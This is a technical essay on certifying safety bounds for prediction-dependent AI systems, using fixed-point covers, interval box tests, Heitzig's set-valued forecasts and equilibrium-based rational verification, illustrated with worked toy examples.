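Every set in the sequence contains all the fixed points. The first set does because it contains every prediction. If a fixed point p is in one set, then f(p) is in the next, and f(p) is p, so the next set contains p too. This holds even if the map is discontinuous or has a large slope. If the map permits several behaviours at one prediction, the verifier includes all of them. It can also add predictions at any step, for example by rounding the ends of an interval outwards, because the larger set still contains every fixed point.

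For the program with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the interval from 0 to 1 becomes 0.2 to 0.7, then 0.3 to 0.55, then 0.35 to 0.475. Every remaining prediction is below 0.5, so the verifier can certify a limit of 0.5 at equilibrium without computing the fixed point, 0.4. It could have stopped earlier, because each of these intervals contains the fixed point.

Analysers for neural networks use the same principle. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) calls an analyser's step "fixpoint set preserving" if it turns any set containing all the true fixed points into another such set. It proves that every sound step has this property when the underlying iteration provably converges to a unique fixed point and its slope is bounded around every point. The analyser can then keep applying sound steps to tighten a set that contains the fixed point.

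The example program's reaction map jumps from 0 to 0.9 at a prediction of 0.3, where it includes every value in between. Applying the map to the interval [0, 1] gives [0, 0.9], and applying it again gives the same interval. This is enough to prove the looser limit of 0.95, but it doesn't show where in [0, 0.9] the fixed points are.

A verifier could instead work upwards, starting with a single answer and adding the reactions to it, but this can miss fixed points. In the example program, the reaction to 0 is 0, so a search that starts there ends without finding 0.9. In Heitzig's startup example, a search that starts from the neutral forecast of 0.4 moves down towards 0.1 and never finds 0.8 or 0.9. It includes 0.1 only if the verifier adds the limit of the sequence. Upward iteration describes what a system can reach from one starting point, so it supports a proof only if the verifier knows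 that the system starts there.

### Tests on small boxes

The example program's interval stops shrinking because a single interval has to hold three separate fixed points. The verifier can cut it into pieces, called boxes because with several probabilities they have several dimensions, and apply two tests to each:

- If a box and its image under the reaction map have no point in common, the box contains no fixed point, because a fixed point would be in both.
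- If the map is continuous and the image lies inside the box, the box contains at least one fixed point, by Brouwer's theorem.

The verifier can discard a box only if the box and its image have no point in common. If a box maps into itself, it contains a fixed point, but there may be others outside it. In the startup example, the box from 0.05 to 0.5 maps into the interval from about 0.075 to 0.42, so it contains a fixed point. A verifier that stopped there would have proved that there is an equilibrium below 0.5, but it would have missed the equilibria at 0.8 and 0.9.

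The table shows the results for the example program when the verifier halves the interval from 0 to 0.9, keeps only the part of each half that overlaps its own image, and then cuts again.

| Box | Image | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.45, cut again |
| 0 to 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.225 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.225 to 0.45, cut again |
| 0.3375 to 0.45 | 0.9 | nothing |
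| 0.225 to 0.3375 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.225 to 0.3375, cut again |

Each further cut discards half of the box around 0.3. After ten cuts, the cover consists of 0, 0.9 and an interval around 0.3 that is less than 0.001 wide.

With the limit of 0.5, the proof of safety fails at 0.9, and cutting the boxes further won't help. The proof should fail, because there is a reflective oracle with which the program takes the unsafe action with probability 0.9. The verifier can also confirm that the violation is real. The map sends every point in the box from 0.85 to 0.95 to 0.9, which is inside the box, so 0.9 is a fixed point that breaks the limit.

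The tests are sound only if the verifier bounds the image of the whole box. Some practical methods evaluate the map at a few points instead. The method in *A Set-Oriented Numerical Approach for Dynamical Systems with Parameter Uncertainty* (2016) discards a box if no test point, for any of a finite list of parameter values, lands in it. A verifier that used such a shortcut on the example program's box from 0.2 to 0.4, testing only the two ends, would get 0 and 0.9. Both are outside the box, so it would discard the box and lose the fixed point at 0.3. Precise images aren't necessary, though. *Provably convergent implementations of the subdivision algorithm* (Rieger, 2017) proves that slightly modified versions of the standard box-cutting method converge without a fine net of sample points or a very accurate approximation of the map.

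Interval tests also deal with the car at the junction from the previous section, where the prediction 0.8 had a residual of only 0.0007 although the only fixed point was 0.1. The box from 0.75 to 0.85 overlaps its image, and near 0.8 the verifier would need boxes narrower than about 0.0007 to separate the two. It is quicker to calculate the difference between the prediction and the reaction directly, which is

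d(p) = p − g(p) = (p − 0.1)((p − 0.8)² + 0.001).

For every p between 0.75 and 0.85, the first factor is at least 0.65 and the second is at least 0.001. The difference is therefore at least 0.00065, so the box contains no fixed point, which rules out the prediction that passed the residual test.

The *Krawczyk test* can show that a box contains exactly one fixed point. Let X be the box, y a point in it, m the slope of d at y, and s the range of slopes that d has across the box. The test calculates

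K = y − d(y)/m + (1 − s/m)(X − y).

The first two terms are one step of Newton's method for finding where d is zero, and the last term accounts for changes in the slope across the box. If K lies strictly inside X, X contains exactly one fixed point. If K and X don't overlap, X contains none. Otherwise, any fixed points in X are in the overlap. *Complete mathematical characterization of two simple toggle-switch biological systems* (2023) uses the first two conclusions to find the equilibria of a model.

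For the junction, the box runs from 0.05 to 0.15 and y = 0.1. Then d(y) = 0, m = 0.491, and the slopes are between 0.348 and 0.639. K is the interval from about 0.085 to 0.115, which lies inside the box, so 0.1 is the only fixed point in the box.

The test also works when the verifier doesn't know the map exactly. *Existence of SRB measures for some Rössler systems* (2026) states the test for a range of parameter values and concludes that the map has exactly one fixed point in the box for each value. A verifier could use such a range to allow for measurement error in the reaction map.

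The boxes have to be small. In *Central configurations in planar n-body problem with equal masses for n=5,6,7* (2018), a search for special arrangements of bodies that attract one another by gravity, the Krawczyk test had no effect on boxes wider than about 0.01. The program therefore has to cut first, although even an inconclusive test often shrinks the region left to cut. *Symmetric Central Configurations in the Concave 4-Body Problem* (2025) also cuts its region into small pieces and tests each one. A cut may pass through a solution, so that neither piece has it strictly inside. *A proof of Jones' conjecture* (2018) faces a similar problem, because cuts can split a whole curve of solutions, and it rejoins the pieces before testing them.

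The main drawback is the number of boxes. Dividing one probability into 100 parts gives 100 boxes, but dividing each of ten probabilities that way gives 10²⁰. The Krawczyk test also requires slopes, so it doesn't apply where a reaction map jumps, as the example program's map does at 0.3.

### Heitzig's set-valued answers

Heitzig proposes sets for a different reason, to stop an oracle from choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts. The oracle reports a set C of probabilities, and people react to the whole set. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces C. The empty set stands for a refusal to answer, so f(∅), called the baseline, is the probability of the event when people get no information.

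Heitzig shows that the condition f(C) in C is too weak for choosing the oracle's set. The set of all probabilities always meets it, and there is no smallest set that meets it. In the startup example, {0.1} and {0.9} both qualify but have nothing in common, so the oracle would again have to choose. The condition also doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. A founder who hears "between 0.1 and 0.9" might settle on 0.8 and act on it.

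Heitzig therefore collects the reactions to every part of the answer:

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The oracle should report a set C for which F(C) = C. Whichever part of C a reader adopts, the resulting probability is in C, and every probability in C results from adopting some part of it.

Such sets exist by the *Knaster–Tarski theorem*, under which every monotone map from a complete lattice to itself has a least and a greatest fixed point. A *complete lattice* is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The sets of probabilities, ordered by inclusion, form one, with unions as least upper bounds and intersections as greatest lower bounds. F is *monotone*, meaning that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C).

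The proof for the least fixed point is short. Call a set C closed off if F(C) ⊆ C, and let L be the intersection of all such sets.

- L is contained in every closed-off set C, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since this is true for all of them, F(L) ⊆ L.
- Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is itself closed off. L is contained in every closed-off set, so L ⊆ F(L).
- Therefore F(L) = L. Every other fixed point is closed off too, so it contains L.

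Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this doesn't require continuity, and it singles out one solution. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report the least fixed point, written C⊥. C⊥ always contains the baseline, so it is never empty. If the forecast doesn't affect the event, C⊥ is a single number, the ordinary forecast.

In the startup example, the founder reacts to the midpoint m and the width w of the range that the oracle announces:

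f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

Here g is the reaction map for single forecasts, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Ambiguity unsettles the founder, so a wide range pulls the startup's probability of success towards the baseline of 0.4. For example, if the oracle announces the range from 0.1 to 0.9, that probability is about 0.41.

Heitzig calculated C⊥ on a fine grid. It consists of the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 and isolated points up to 0.40. The only equilibrium in it is 0.1. The calculation works upwards from the baseline of 0.4, which is below the boundary at 0.8, so it never reaches the two optimistic equilibria.

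Heitzig also defines a variant, C\*, as the smallest set that satisfies F(C) = C and contains the baseline and every individual forecast that would come true. In the example, C\* is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

Of the two, only C\* is an equilibrium cover. Suppose the specification limits the probability of success to 0.5. A verifier that used C⊥ as its self-model would certify the startup, but if the investors are all acting on a forecast of 0.9, the true probability is 0.9. C⊥ is sound in the narrower case where the developer publishes it and everyone takes their forecast from some part of it. The outcome then stays in C⊥, because F(C⊥) = C⊥.

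Calculating C\* directly requires a list of all the self-consistent forecasts, which is what the verifier is trying to find. The verifier can instead apply F repeatedly, starting with the set of all probabilities, and every resulting set contains all of C\*. In the startup example, the first step gives the interval from 0.05 to 0.95, the second gives about 0.075 to 0.933, and further steps shrink it towards 0.1 to 0.9, which is C\*.

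The first of these steps gives the set of everything the world might do in response to any answer. Heitzig rejects reporting this set because it is too wide to be informative and because announcing it would generally lead to a different set of possible responses. A verifier doesn't announce its cover, so it only needs the cover to contain every equilibrium.

A further variant allows only intervals as answers. Suppose that g is continuous and never decreases, and that the reaction to an announced range always lies within the range of reactions to its individual values. The least fixed point is then the interval between the baseline and the equilibrium that repeated forecasting reaches from the baseline. With this g and a baseline of 0.4, it would run from 0.1 to 0.4. The scattered points appear because Heitzig's founder breaks the second condition: ambiguity pulls her reaction towards 0.4.

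### Rounding outwards

A computer can store only finitely many different sets, so it has to round. For a single probability, it can round the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up, for example to two decimal places. The rounded interval contains the exact one, so it still covers everything the exact one covered.

With several probabilities, the answers are convex sets in several dimensions, and Heitzig rounds them to *polytopes*, which are solid shapes with flat faces. Polytopes with corners on a grid don't work, because the overlap of two of them can have corners off the grid. A set may then have no smallest polytope around it. Heitzig instead fixes in advance which faces a polytope can have. Each face comes from an inequality

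z₁x₁ + … + z_d x_d ≤ c,

where x₁ to x_d are the d coordinates, the z's are whole numbers from −k to k, and c is a multiple of 1/k. There are finitely many such polytopes, and the overlap of any two is another one. Every convex set therefore has a smallest polytope from this family around it.

Heitzig proves that this rounding moves no boundary by more than 3d/k. The iteration must stop because the family is finite, and its result contains the exact answer. The result also reproduces itself to within 3d/k when the oracle announces it, so a larger k tightens both bounds.

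A finite calculation can still take far too long. With three coordinates and an accuracy of 0.01, k has to be 900, and Heitzig's upper bound on the number of steps is about 3 × 10¹⁶. That bound is for the worst case, but each step also has to account for the reaction to every part of the current answer. Conditions like the one in the interval variant reduce that work.

### When sets of distributions settle

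Heitzig's oracle reports a set once. A system that keeps learning would update its set repeatedly, and Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, study when such a sequence of credal sets converges. They consider updates that keep every credal set between a smallest set A and a largest set B. If the update is monotone and continuous, repeating it from A gives a growing sequence that converges to the least fixed set, meaning the smallest set that the update leaves unchanged. Repeating it from B gives a shrinking sequence that converges to the greatest fixed set. If these two limits are equal, the sequence converges to the same set from any starting set between A and B.

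The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that the least and greatest fixed sets exist, but not that ordinary iteration reaches them. Caprio and colleagues show that it does, using continuity and the compactness of the space of credal sets, which means that every sequence in the space has a subsequence converging to a point in it.

They also allow the update rule to change between steps, as it does when a developer keeps modifying a system. They define an *upper envelope*, which combines the results of all the permitted rules into one credal set. Applying the envelope repeatedly, starting from B, gives sets that contain the system's state at every step, whichever of these rules the developer used and in whatever order.

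One example fits the program with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, or equivalently 0.4 + 0.5(p − 0.4). If the multiplier 0.5 can change every round to any value from 0.1 to 0.5, the earlier bound on the distance from 0.4 still holds. The verifier can therefore certify the limit of 0.5 from the third round on without knowing which multipliers the developer will use.

The verifier can apply the upper half of this argument even when the rules don't share a fixed point. Suppose the factor stays at 0.5, but the constant can be anything from 0.175 to 0.225 in each round instead of always 0.2. The program may never settle, but its output probability after n rounds is at most 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5ⁿ, which is below 0.5 from the fourth round on.

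A credal set can also converge without becoming informative. Caprio and colleagues consider applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in a set. If the likelihood is always positive, every possible posterior comes from some prior, so updating the set of all distributions returns the same set. A verifier that starts with this set because it is completely ignorant, and updates this way, learns nothing however much evidence it receives.

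More useful conclusions need stronger assumptions. Caprio and colleagues study random processes whose exact dynamics are unknown. They show that if all the candidate dynamics contract at a common rate, every credal set converges exponentially fast to the same limiting set, which may still contain many distributions.

A stable set can also contain a system that is not stable. The contrary program's reaction map swaps 0 and 1, so it maps the set {0, 1} to itself, but with delayed predictions the program changes its behaviour in every round.

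### Systems that are not at an equilibrium

An equilibrium cover may exclude the contrary program's behaviour altogether. Suppose the predictions are divided into three boxes, low (0 to 0.4), middle (0.4 to 0.6) and high (0.6 to 1). The low box maps to 1 and the high box maps to 0, so neither overlaps its own image, and the verifier discards both. The remaining middle box is a correct equilibrium cover, but the delayed program is never in it.

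The verifier can find such behaviour by drawing an arrow from each box to every box that its image touches. *On parameter loci of the Hénon family* (2015) uses a graph like this to search for repeating behaviour in a dynamical system. A box with no arrow to itself contains no fixed point, and a cycle of n points produces a closed loop of n arrows. The contrary program has arrows from low to high and from high to low, so its alternation appears as a loop. If the system might read delayed predictions, the verifier has to keep the boxes on such loops.

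The standard box-cutting methods for dynamical systems keep even more, because they discard a box only if no remaining box maps to it. *A set-oriented path following method for the approximation of parameter dependent attractors* (2019) states that the remaining boxes always contain the *relative global attractor*, which here is the set of predictions left after applying the reaction map to all predictions any number of times. *Revealing the intrinsic geometry of finite dimensional invariant sets* (2019) points out that this attractor may contain several separate invariant sets and the paths between them.

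For the startup, the attractor is the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9, while an equilibrium cover can be just three tiny intervals. A forecast that drifts from just below 0.8 down to 0.1 passes through 0.5, which is in the attractor but not in a tight equilibrium cover.

Even the attractor describes only long-run behaviour. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the attractor is the single point 0.4, but a program that starts from a prediction of 1 has an output probability of 0.7 in its first round. A certificate for the whole deployment has to use the interval from 0.2 to 0.7, which results from applying f once to all predictions between 0 and 1 and contains the output probability in every round.

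Some learning systems may never settle at an equilibrium. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (2026) analyses a model in which agents combine their beliefs and learn from evidence. The model has three fixed points, at which the agents' shared belief is correct, partly correct or false. At some rates of combining beliefs and receiving evidence, only the correct fixed point is stable. At other rates, all three are unstable, so the slightest disturbance moves the agents away from any of them. An equilibrium cover would then list three states in which the agents don't remain.

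If the system is close to an equilibrium, the verifier can adjust for the difference. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies sets of possible outcomes that should contain the actual outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. *Conformal prediction* produces these sets by using held-out data to check how unusual each outcome would be for the model. The guarantee requires future data to come from the same source as the held-out data, which isn't the case if deploying a different model changes the data.

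Their bound uses a sensitivity L. If two models are a distance d apart, the probability of any event differs by at most Ld between the data they produce. A developer can therefore deploy a model within ε of equilibrium, collect fresh data from it, and calibrate the sets on those data. At equilibrium, the sets then contain the outcome with probability at least 0.90 − Lε, which is 0.85 when L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The distance is the same in both directions, so a guarantee that holds at equilibrium also loses at most Lε for a system within ε of it.

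### Letting the policy do anything in a stated class

A verifier can avoid the question of equilibrium by assuming only that the policy's behaviour falls within a stated class. It must then check that every behaviour in the class meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this method for models of people, but it doesn't depend on the agent being human.

For the example program, the verifier can keep the code unchanged and let q, the probability that the oracle answers yes, take any value from 0 to 1. The output probability, 0.9q, is then between 0 and 0.9. The verifier found the same interval earlier by applying the reaction map once, but this derivation doesn't use fixed points. The derivation covers a reflective oracle, a poor approximation of one, an outdated answer and an answer that an attacker has changed.

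Dalrymple and colleagues note that a single system can combine models of different strength, with stronger ones for its engineering and weaker ones for its interactions with people. The example program's self-model does this, with an exact model of the code and almost no model of the predictor. For a large neural network, we can learn much less about behaviour from the code, so the class of policies has to be defined another way. A shield that blocks forbidden actions can define it, because the network and shield together stay in the class whatever the network does.

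### The price of a wide set

The table compares four self-models for the example program.

| Probability of output 1 | When the self-model is sound | Proves the limit of 0.95 | Proves the limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | always | no | no |
| 0 to 0.9 | always, for this code | yes | no |
| 0, 0.3 or 0.9 | with a reflective oracle | yes | no |
| 0 to 0.18 | with the gradually updated oracle, if q starts at 0.2 | yes | yes |

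Replacing the interval from 0 to 0.9 with three points didn't improve the upper limit here, because that limit depends only on the largest value. It also made the self-model sound in fewer cases. An oracle that is still updating may answer yes half of the time, giving an output probability of 0.45, which isn't one of the three points. The last row is narrower because it also uses the fact that q starts in the basin of the fixed point 0 in this deployment.

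Refinement helps more when the specification depends on the combination of several probabilities. The two delivery robots keep right with probabilities s₁ and s₂, and they collide if they choose different sides. If the self-model allows every combination, it includes the case where one always keeps left and the other always keeps right, so the verifier can't rule out that they collide every time. Dividing each probability's range into thirds gives nine boxes. In the box where s₁ is low and s₂ is high, the first robot's best response is to keep right and the second's is to keep left, so the box's image is in the opposite corner and the verifier discards the box.

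The same test removes five more boxes and leaves three, where the probabilities are both low, both medium or both high. The low box shrinks to the case where both robots keep left, and the high box shrinks to the case where both keep right. There are no collisions in either case. In the middle box, the collision rate is at most 5/9, and further cuts bring this bound down towards the true worst case of 1/2. This proof assumes the robots are at equilibrium. If they are still learning about each other, one may keep left while the other keeps right.

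Cutting removes only the width that comes from imprecise calculation. When the cover contains a real equilibrium that breaks the specification, the developer has to supply a new fact, such as the starting value of q, or change the system. Testing whether a box maps into itself helps tell the two cases apart, because passing the test proves that a bad equilibrium exists.

If neither applies yet, the verification is inconclusive. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use this uncertainty by taking a set of probabilities of harm instead of a single estimate, and choosing whether to deploy, abstain or defer based on the highest probability in the set.

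Some sets have to be wide because the data can't show which equilibrium the system is heading for. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove this with two worlds in which a developer repeatedly retrains a forecast of a yes-or-no event. In one world, the event's probability is the forecast plus a small amount ε, up to a maximum of 1 − ε. In the other, it is the forecast minus ε, down to a minimum of ε. With ε = 0.01, retraining leads to a forecast of 0.99 in the first world and 0.01 in the second.

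The event's probability differs by at most 0.02 between the two worlds, whatever forecast the developer deploys. For any fixed number of observations, a small enough ε makes the worlds practically impossible to tell apart. A set that contains the outcome 90 percent of the time at both equilibria must then include both "yes" and "no", so it gives no information about the outcome. Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that if L is 1 or more, no method using a limited number of observations can always give both the promised coverage and an informative set.

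Informative sets are possible when the sensitivity L is below 1, but the data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)². A system with L = 0.5 needs about four times as much data as one whose forecasts don't affect the outcome, and a system with L = 0.9 needs about a hundred times as much.

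## Checking a property at every equilibrium of a game

When several agents predict one another, the fixed points a verifier has to check are often the Nash equilibria of a game. For the agents Fallenstein and colleagues describe, reflective oracles correspond to Nash equilibria, so a claim about these agents holds under every reflective oracle exactly when it holds at every Nash equilibrium of their game.

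Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to turn programs into games. For the example program, which outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if the oracle answers yes to (M, 0.3), the game has three players. Player 1 chooses the oracle's answer. Player 1 receives 0.3 for choosing no. For choosing yes, player 1 receives 0.9 if player 2 also chooses yes and 0 otherwise. Players 2 and 3 play a version of Matching Pennies whose payoffs force player 2 to choose yes exactly as often as player 1 does. If player 1 chooses yes with probability q, so does player 2, and choosing yes gives player 1 an average payoff of 0.9q, which is also the probability that the program outputs 1. Player 1 prefers yes when 0.9q is above 0.3 and no when it is below. The equilibria have q = 0, 1/3 or 1, the same three values as before.

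### Rational verification

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, use the name *rational verification* for checking a system's properties on the assumption that its agents play a Nash equilibrium. An ordinary model checker considers every possible run of a system, including runs in which agents act against their own goals. Rational verification considers only the equilibrium runs, and it asks two questions about a property:

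- *E-Nash*: does the property hold at some Nash equilibrium?
- *A-Nash*: does it hold at all of them?

Suppose two warehouse robots each choose between action A, lifting one end of a heavy shelf, and action B, carrying parcels. A robot that chooses A gets a reward of 4 if the other robot also chooses A, and 0 otherwise. A robot that chooses B always gets a reward of 3.

If the other robot chooses A with probability s, the expected payoff of choosing A is 4s. So A is better when s is above 3/4, B is better when s is below 3/4, and the two are equally good when s is exactly 3/4. This gives three equilibria.

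| Equilibrium | Probability that they move the shelf | Probability that one robot lifts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 | 0 |
| Both choose B | 0 | 0 |
| Each chooses A with probability 3/4 | 9/16 | 3/8 |

The property "the robots move the shelf" passes E-Nash because of the first equilibrium and fails A-Nash because of the second. "No robot lifts alone" also passes E-Nash and fails A-Nash, but it fails only at the random equilibrium. A tool that checks only deterministic strategies would report that no robot lifts alone at any equilibrium.

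### How EVE answers the two questions

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues built such a tool, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). It analyses systems that run forever, in which every agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic strategy with finite memory. Each agent has a goal that a run either meets or fails. The goals and the property to be checked are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The shelf game doesn't fit this format, because its payoffs have three levels and one of its equilibria uses random strategies.

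EVE works in five steps:

1. It translates the goals into automata and combines them with the system. In the resulting *parity game*, each state has a number for each agent, and an agent meets its goal if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. This step preserves all the equilibria.
2. It picks a set of agents who are to meet their goals, the winners. It tries every possible set in turn.
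3. For each of the other agents, the losers, it finds the states from which everyone else, acting together, can keep that agent from its goal forever.
4. It deletes all other states. It also deletes every joint move that would let a loser escape to a deleted state by changing only its own action.
5. It searches what is left for an infinite run that meets every winner's goal and, for E-Nash, also has the property.

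Any run that EVE finds in step 5 is an equilibrium run, because the winners gain nothing by leaving it and a loser who leaves it ends up in a state where the others can punish that player forever. EVE also misses no equilibrium run, because each one remains after the deletions for the right set of winners.

For A-Nash, EVE searches for an equilibrium that violates the property. If it finds one, it returns the agents' strategies as a counterexample. If it finds none, either the property holds at every equilibrium or there are no equilibria, so the developer should also run EVE's test for whether an equilibrium exists.

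One experiment used servers that hold copies of the same data. Each server alternates between serving clients and exchanging updates with the others, and its goal is to keep exchanging updates. EVE proved that at every equilibrium at least one server keeps returning to its clients. This took 0.08 seconds for two servers, 26 seconds for five and 336 seconds for six. With seven servers, EVE reached its two-hour limit, although the system had only 128 states. Two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, ran out of time with five servers. On a voting protocol with eight agents, EVE answered the A-Nash question in about 12 minutes.

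In another experiment, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each has to reach the other's corner. EVE searched for an equilibrium in which they never collide, which took 49 seconds on average on 7 × 7 grids. The robots must move at every step, so a collision-free equilibrium may depend on whether one robot has room to move back and forth safely while the other passes.

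### Simplifying a game can remove its equilibria

A verifier normally simplifies a large model before checking it, but this is risky when the property concerns equilibria. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018) give a three-agent example in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*. A standard optimisation merges two identical parts of the system without changing any of its temporal-logic properties. But the original has a Nash equilibrium and the simplified version has none, so every property holds vacuously at all equilibria of the simplified version.

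The problem arises when strategies depend only on which states the system has visited, because merging states can hide a move that other agents would have reacted to. EVE avoids it by letting strategies also depend on the agents' past actions. On enlarged versions of the simplified system, EVE found an equilibrium but the other two tools found none.

Sound abstraction doesn't solve the general problem. Suppose the model gives each warehouse robot a third action that always has a payoff of 5, which the real robots don't have. The model allows everything the real robots can do, but its only equilibrium is the one in which both take the third action. The developer can't learn anything about the real robots' equilibria from a proof about that one. A model used for rational verification therefore has to be accurate about what the agents can't do as well as what they can.

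### What the complexity results imply for large systems

EVE's worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of states of the original system, exponential in the number of agents, and doubly exponential in the length of their goals. No algorithm can avoid the double exponential, because E-Nash with LTL goals is *2EXPTIME-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in doubly exponential time.

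Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that the problem is much easier with simpler goals, such as *GR(1)* formulas and *mean-payoff* goals. A GR(1) formula has the form "if these conditions keep recurring, then those conditions keep recurring". An agent with a mean-payoff goal maximises its long-run average reward.

| Agents' goals | Property | Complexity of E-Nash |
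|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for any fixed number of agents |

These results assume that every agent sees the whole state. With imperfect information and more than two agents, no algorithm can decide the question in general. This is a serious limitation for AI systems, which rarely see one another's internal states. A developer who wants an exact answer therefore needs a small model with few agents and simple goals, or a set that is easier to compute and contains all the equilibria.

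### A fixed policy among rational agents

A developer verifying a system often knows its policy and is uncertain only about how others will respond. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) studies this case. One player, Leader, follows a given policy, which doesn't have to be good for Leader. The other players respond with strategies such that none of them can gain by changing only their own. The verifier has to show that Leader's payoff is above a threshold for every such response.

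Their method builds the policy's memory into the states of the game, so that Leader has no choices left, and then checks every equilibrium of the resulting *product game*. If the policy is only partly specified, an extra player, Demon, chooses among the actions the policy permits. Demon's payoff is always 0, so any choice is rational for it, and the check covers every policy that fits the partial specification.

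In the shelf game, suppose the first robot's policy is always to choose A. The second robot then earns 4 from A and 3 from B, so its only rational response is A, and the robots move the shelf. If the first robot chooses A only 80 percent of the time, the second still earns 3.2 on average from A, so it always chooses A and lifts alone one time in five. Either way, fixing the first robot's policy leaves only one equilibrium. But if the first robot's choice depends on a prediction of what the second will do, the verifier has to consider all three equilibria again.

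Checking that a property holds at every equilibrium is coNP-complete for parity and mean-payoff goals, which means that any violation has a short proof, but there may be no short proof that violations are absent. The problem is undecidable when each agent's goal is to keep a resource such as fuel from running out.

A Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that no rational agent would carry out. In an example from Brice and colleagues, two players could each earn 1 if the first moved, but the first stays put and both earn 0, because the second threatens to respond to the move in a way that also leaves both with 0. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history. This stricter condition can be easier to check. For random systems with a time limit, *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent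 Game Systems* (2025) shows that checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, while checking whether they form a subgame-perfect one needs only polynomial memory.

A mean-payoff game may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, and then every policy passes the test because there are no equilibria to check. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, calls this the "temptation of chaos" and gives an example in which Leader always earns 0 but the test certifies a payoff above 1. Brice fixes the test by letting the other agents pass up gains of at most ε, finding the smallest ε for which a response exists, and checking every response for that ε. In the example, the smallest ε is 1, and the fixed test correctly rejects the claim that Leader earns more than 1.

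### Rationalizable strategies

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about the others' strategies, and those beliefs are correct. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (Nakanishi, Takata and Seki, 2024) argues that the assumption of correct beliefs is often too strong, because agents may not know one another's strategies. It assumes only *common knowledge of rationality*: every agent is rational, every agent knows this, every agent knows that every agent knows it, and so on.

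In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what this assumption implies for games in which each agent acts once. An action is *rationalizable* if it survives every round of an elimination process. Each round removes every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other agents' remaining actions. Every action used in a Nash equilibrium survives, because it is a best response to the other agents' equilibrium actions, which also survive.

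In the shelf game, elimination removes nothing, because A is a robot's best response if it expects the other to lift, and B is its best response if it expects the other to carry parcels. One robot may therefore lift just because it wrongly expects the other to lift too, and the verifier can't rule out that a robot lifts alone every time.

Elimination helps more if the first robot's payoff from carrying parcels is 5 instead of 3. A is then never its best response, so we delete it in the first round. In the second round, the second robot would be lifting alone if it chose A, so we delete A for it too. The only remaining outcome is that both carry parcels.

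This check takes little computation for small one-shot games, but a weaker assumption about rationality doesn't always reduce the computation that verification needs. For games on graphs, Nakanishi and colleagues' upper bound on the computation needed to check a property under common knowledge of rationality is much higher than their bound for Nash equilibrium.

### Correlated equilibria and linear programs

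Rationalizability allows agents to have wrong beliefs about one another. A *correlated equilibrium* instead allows their choices to be linked. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action from a known probability distribution and privately tells each agent its part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying. Let x(i, s) be the probability that an agent's instruction is i and the others' instructions are s, and let u be the agent's payoff. As *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) states the condition, for every agent and every pair of its actions i and j,

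Σₛ [u(i, s) − u(j, s)] x(i, s) ≥ 0.

These inequalities are linear in x, so the correlated equilibria form a polytope. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) uses the fact that this polytope contains every Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium the agents choose independently, so an agent's instruction gives it no information about the others, and the agent still has no reason to disobey. A verifier can use a linear program to find the highest probability of a violation in the polytope, which is also an upper bound for every Nash equilibrium.

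For the shelf game, write AB for the outcome in which the first robot chooses A and the second chooses B, and similarly for the other outcomes. The inequalities reduce to four:

- x(AA) ≥ 3x(AB) and x(AA) ≥ 3x(BA)
- x(BB) ≥ x(AB)/3 and x(BB) ≥ x(BA)/3

Let L = x(AB) + x(BA) be the probability that a robot lifts alone. Averaging each pair gives x(AA) ≥ 3L/2 and x(BB) ≥ L/6. The probabilities add to 1, so L + 3L/2 + L/6 ≤ 1, and L is at most 3/8. The random Nash equilibrium has L = 3/8, so the linear program loses no precision here. A solver can also output how it combined the inequalities, which lets a much simpler program check the bound.

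The bound is looser for the probability that the *first* robot lifts alone.

| Assumption | Either robot lifts alone, at most | First robot lifts alone, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Any Nash equilibrium | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 0.375 | 0.231 |
| Rationalizable actions | 1 | 1 |

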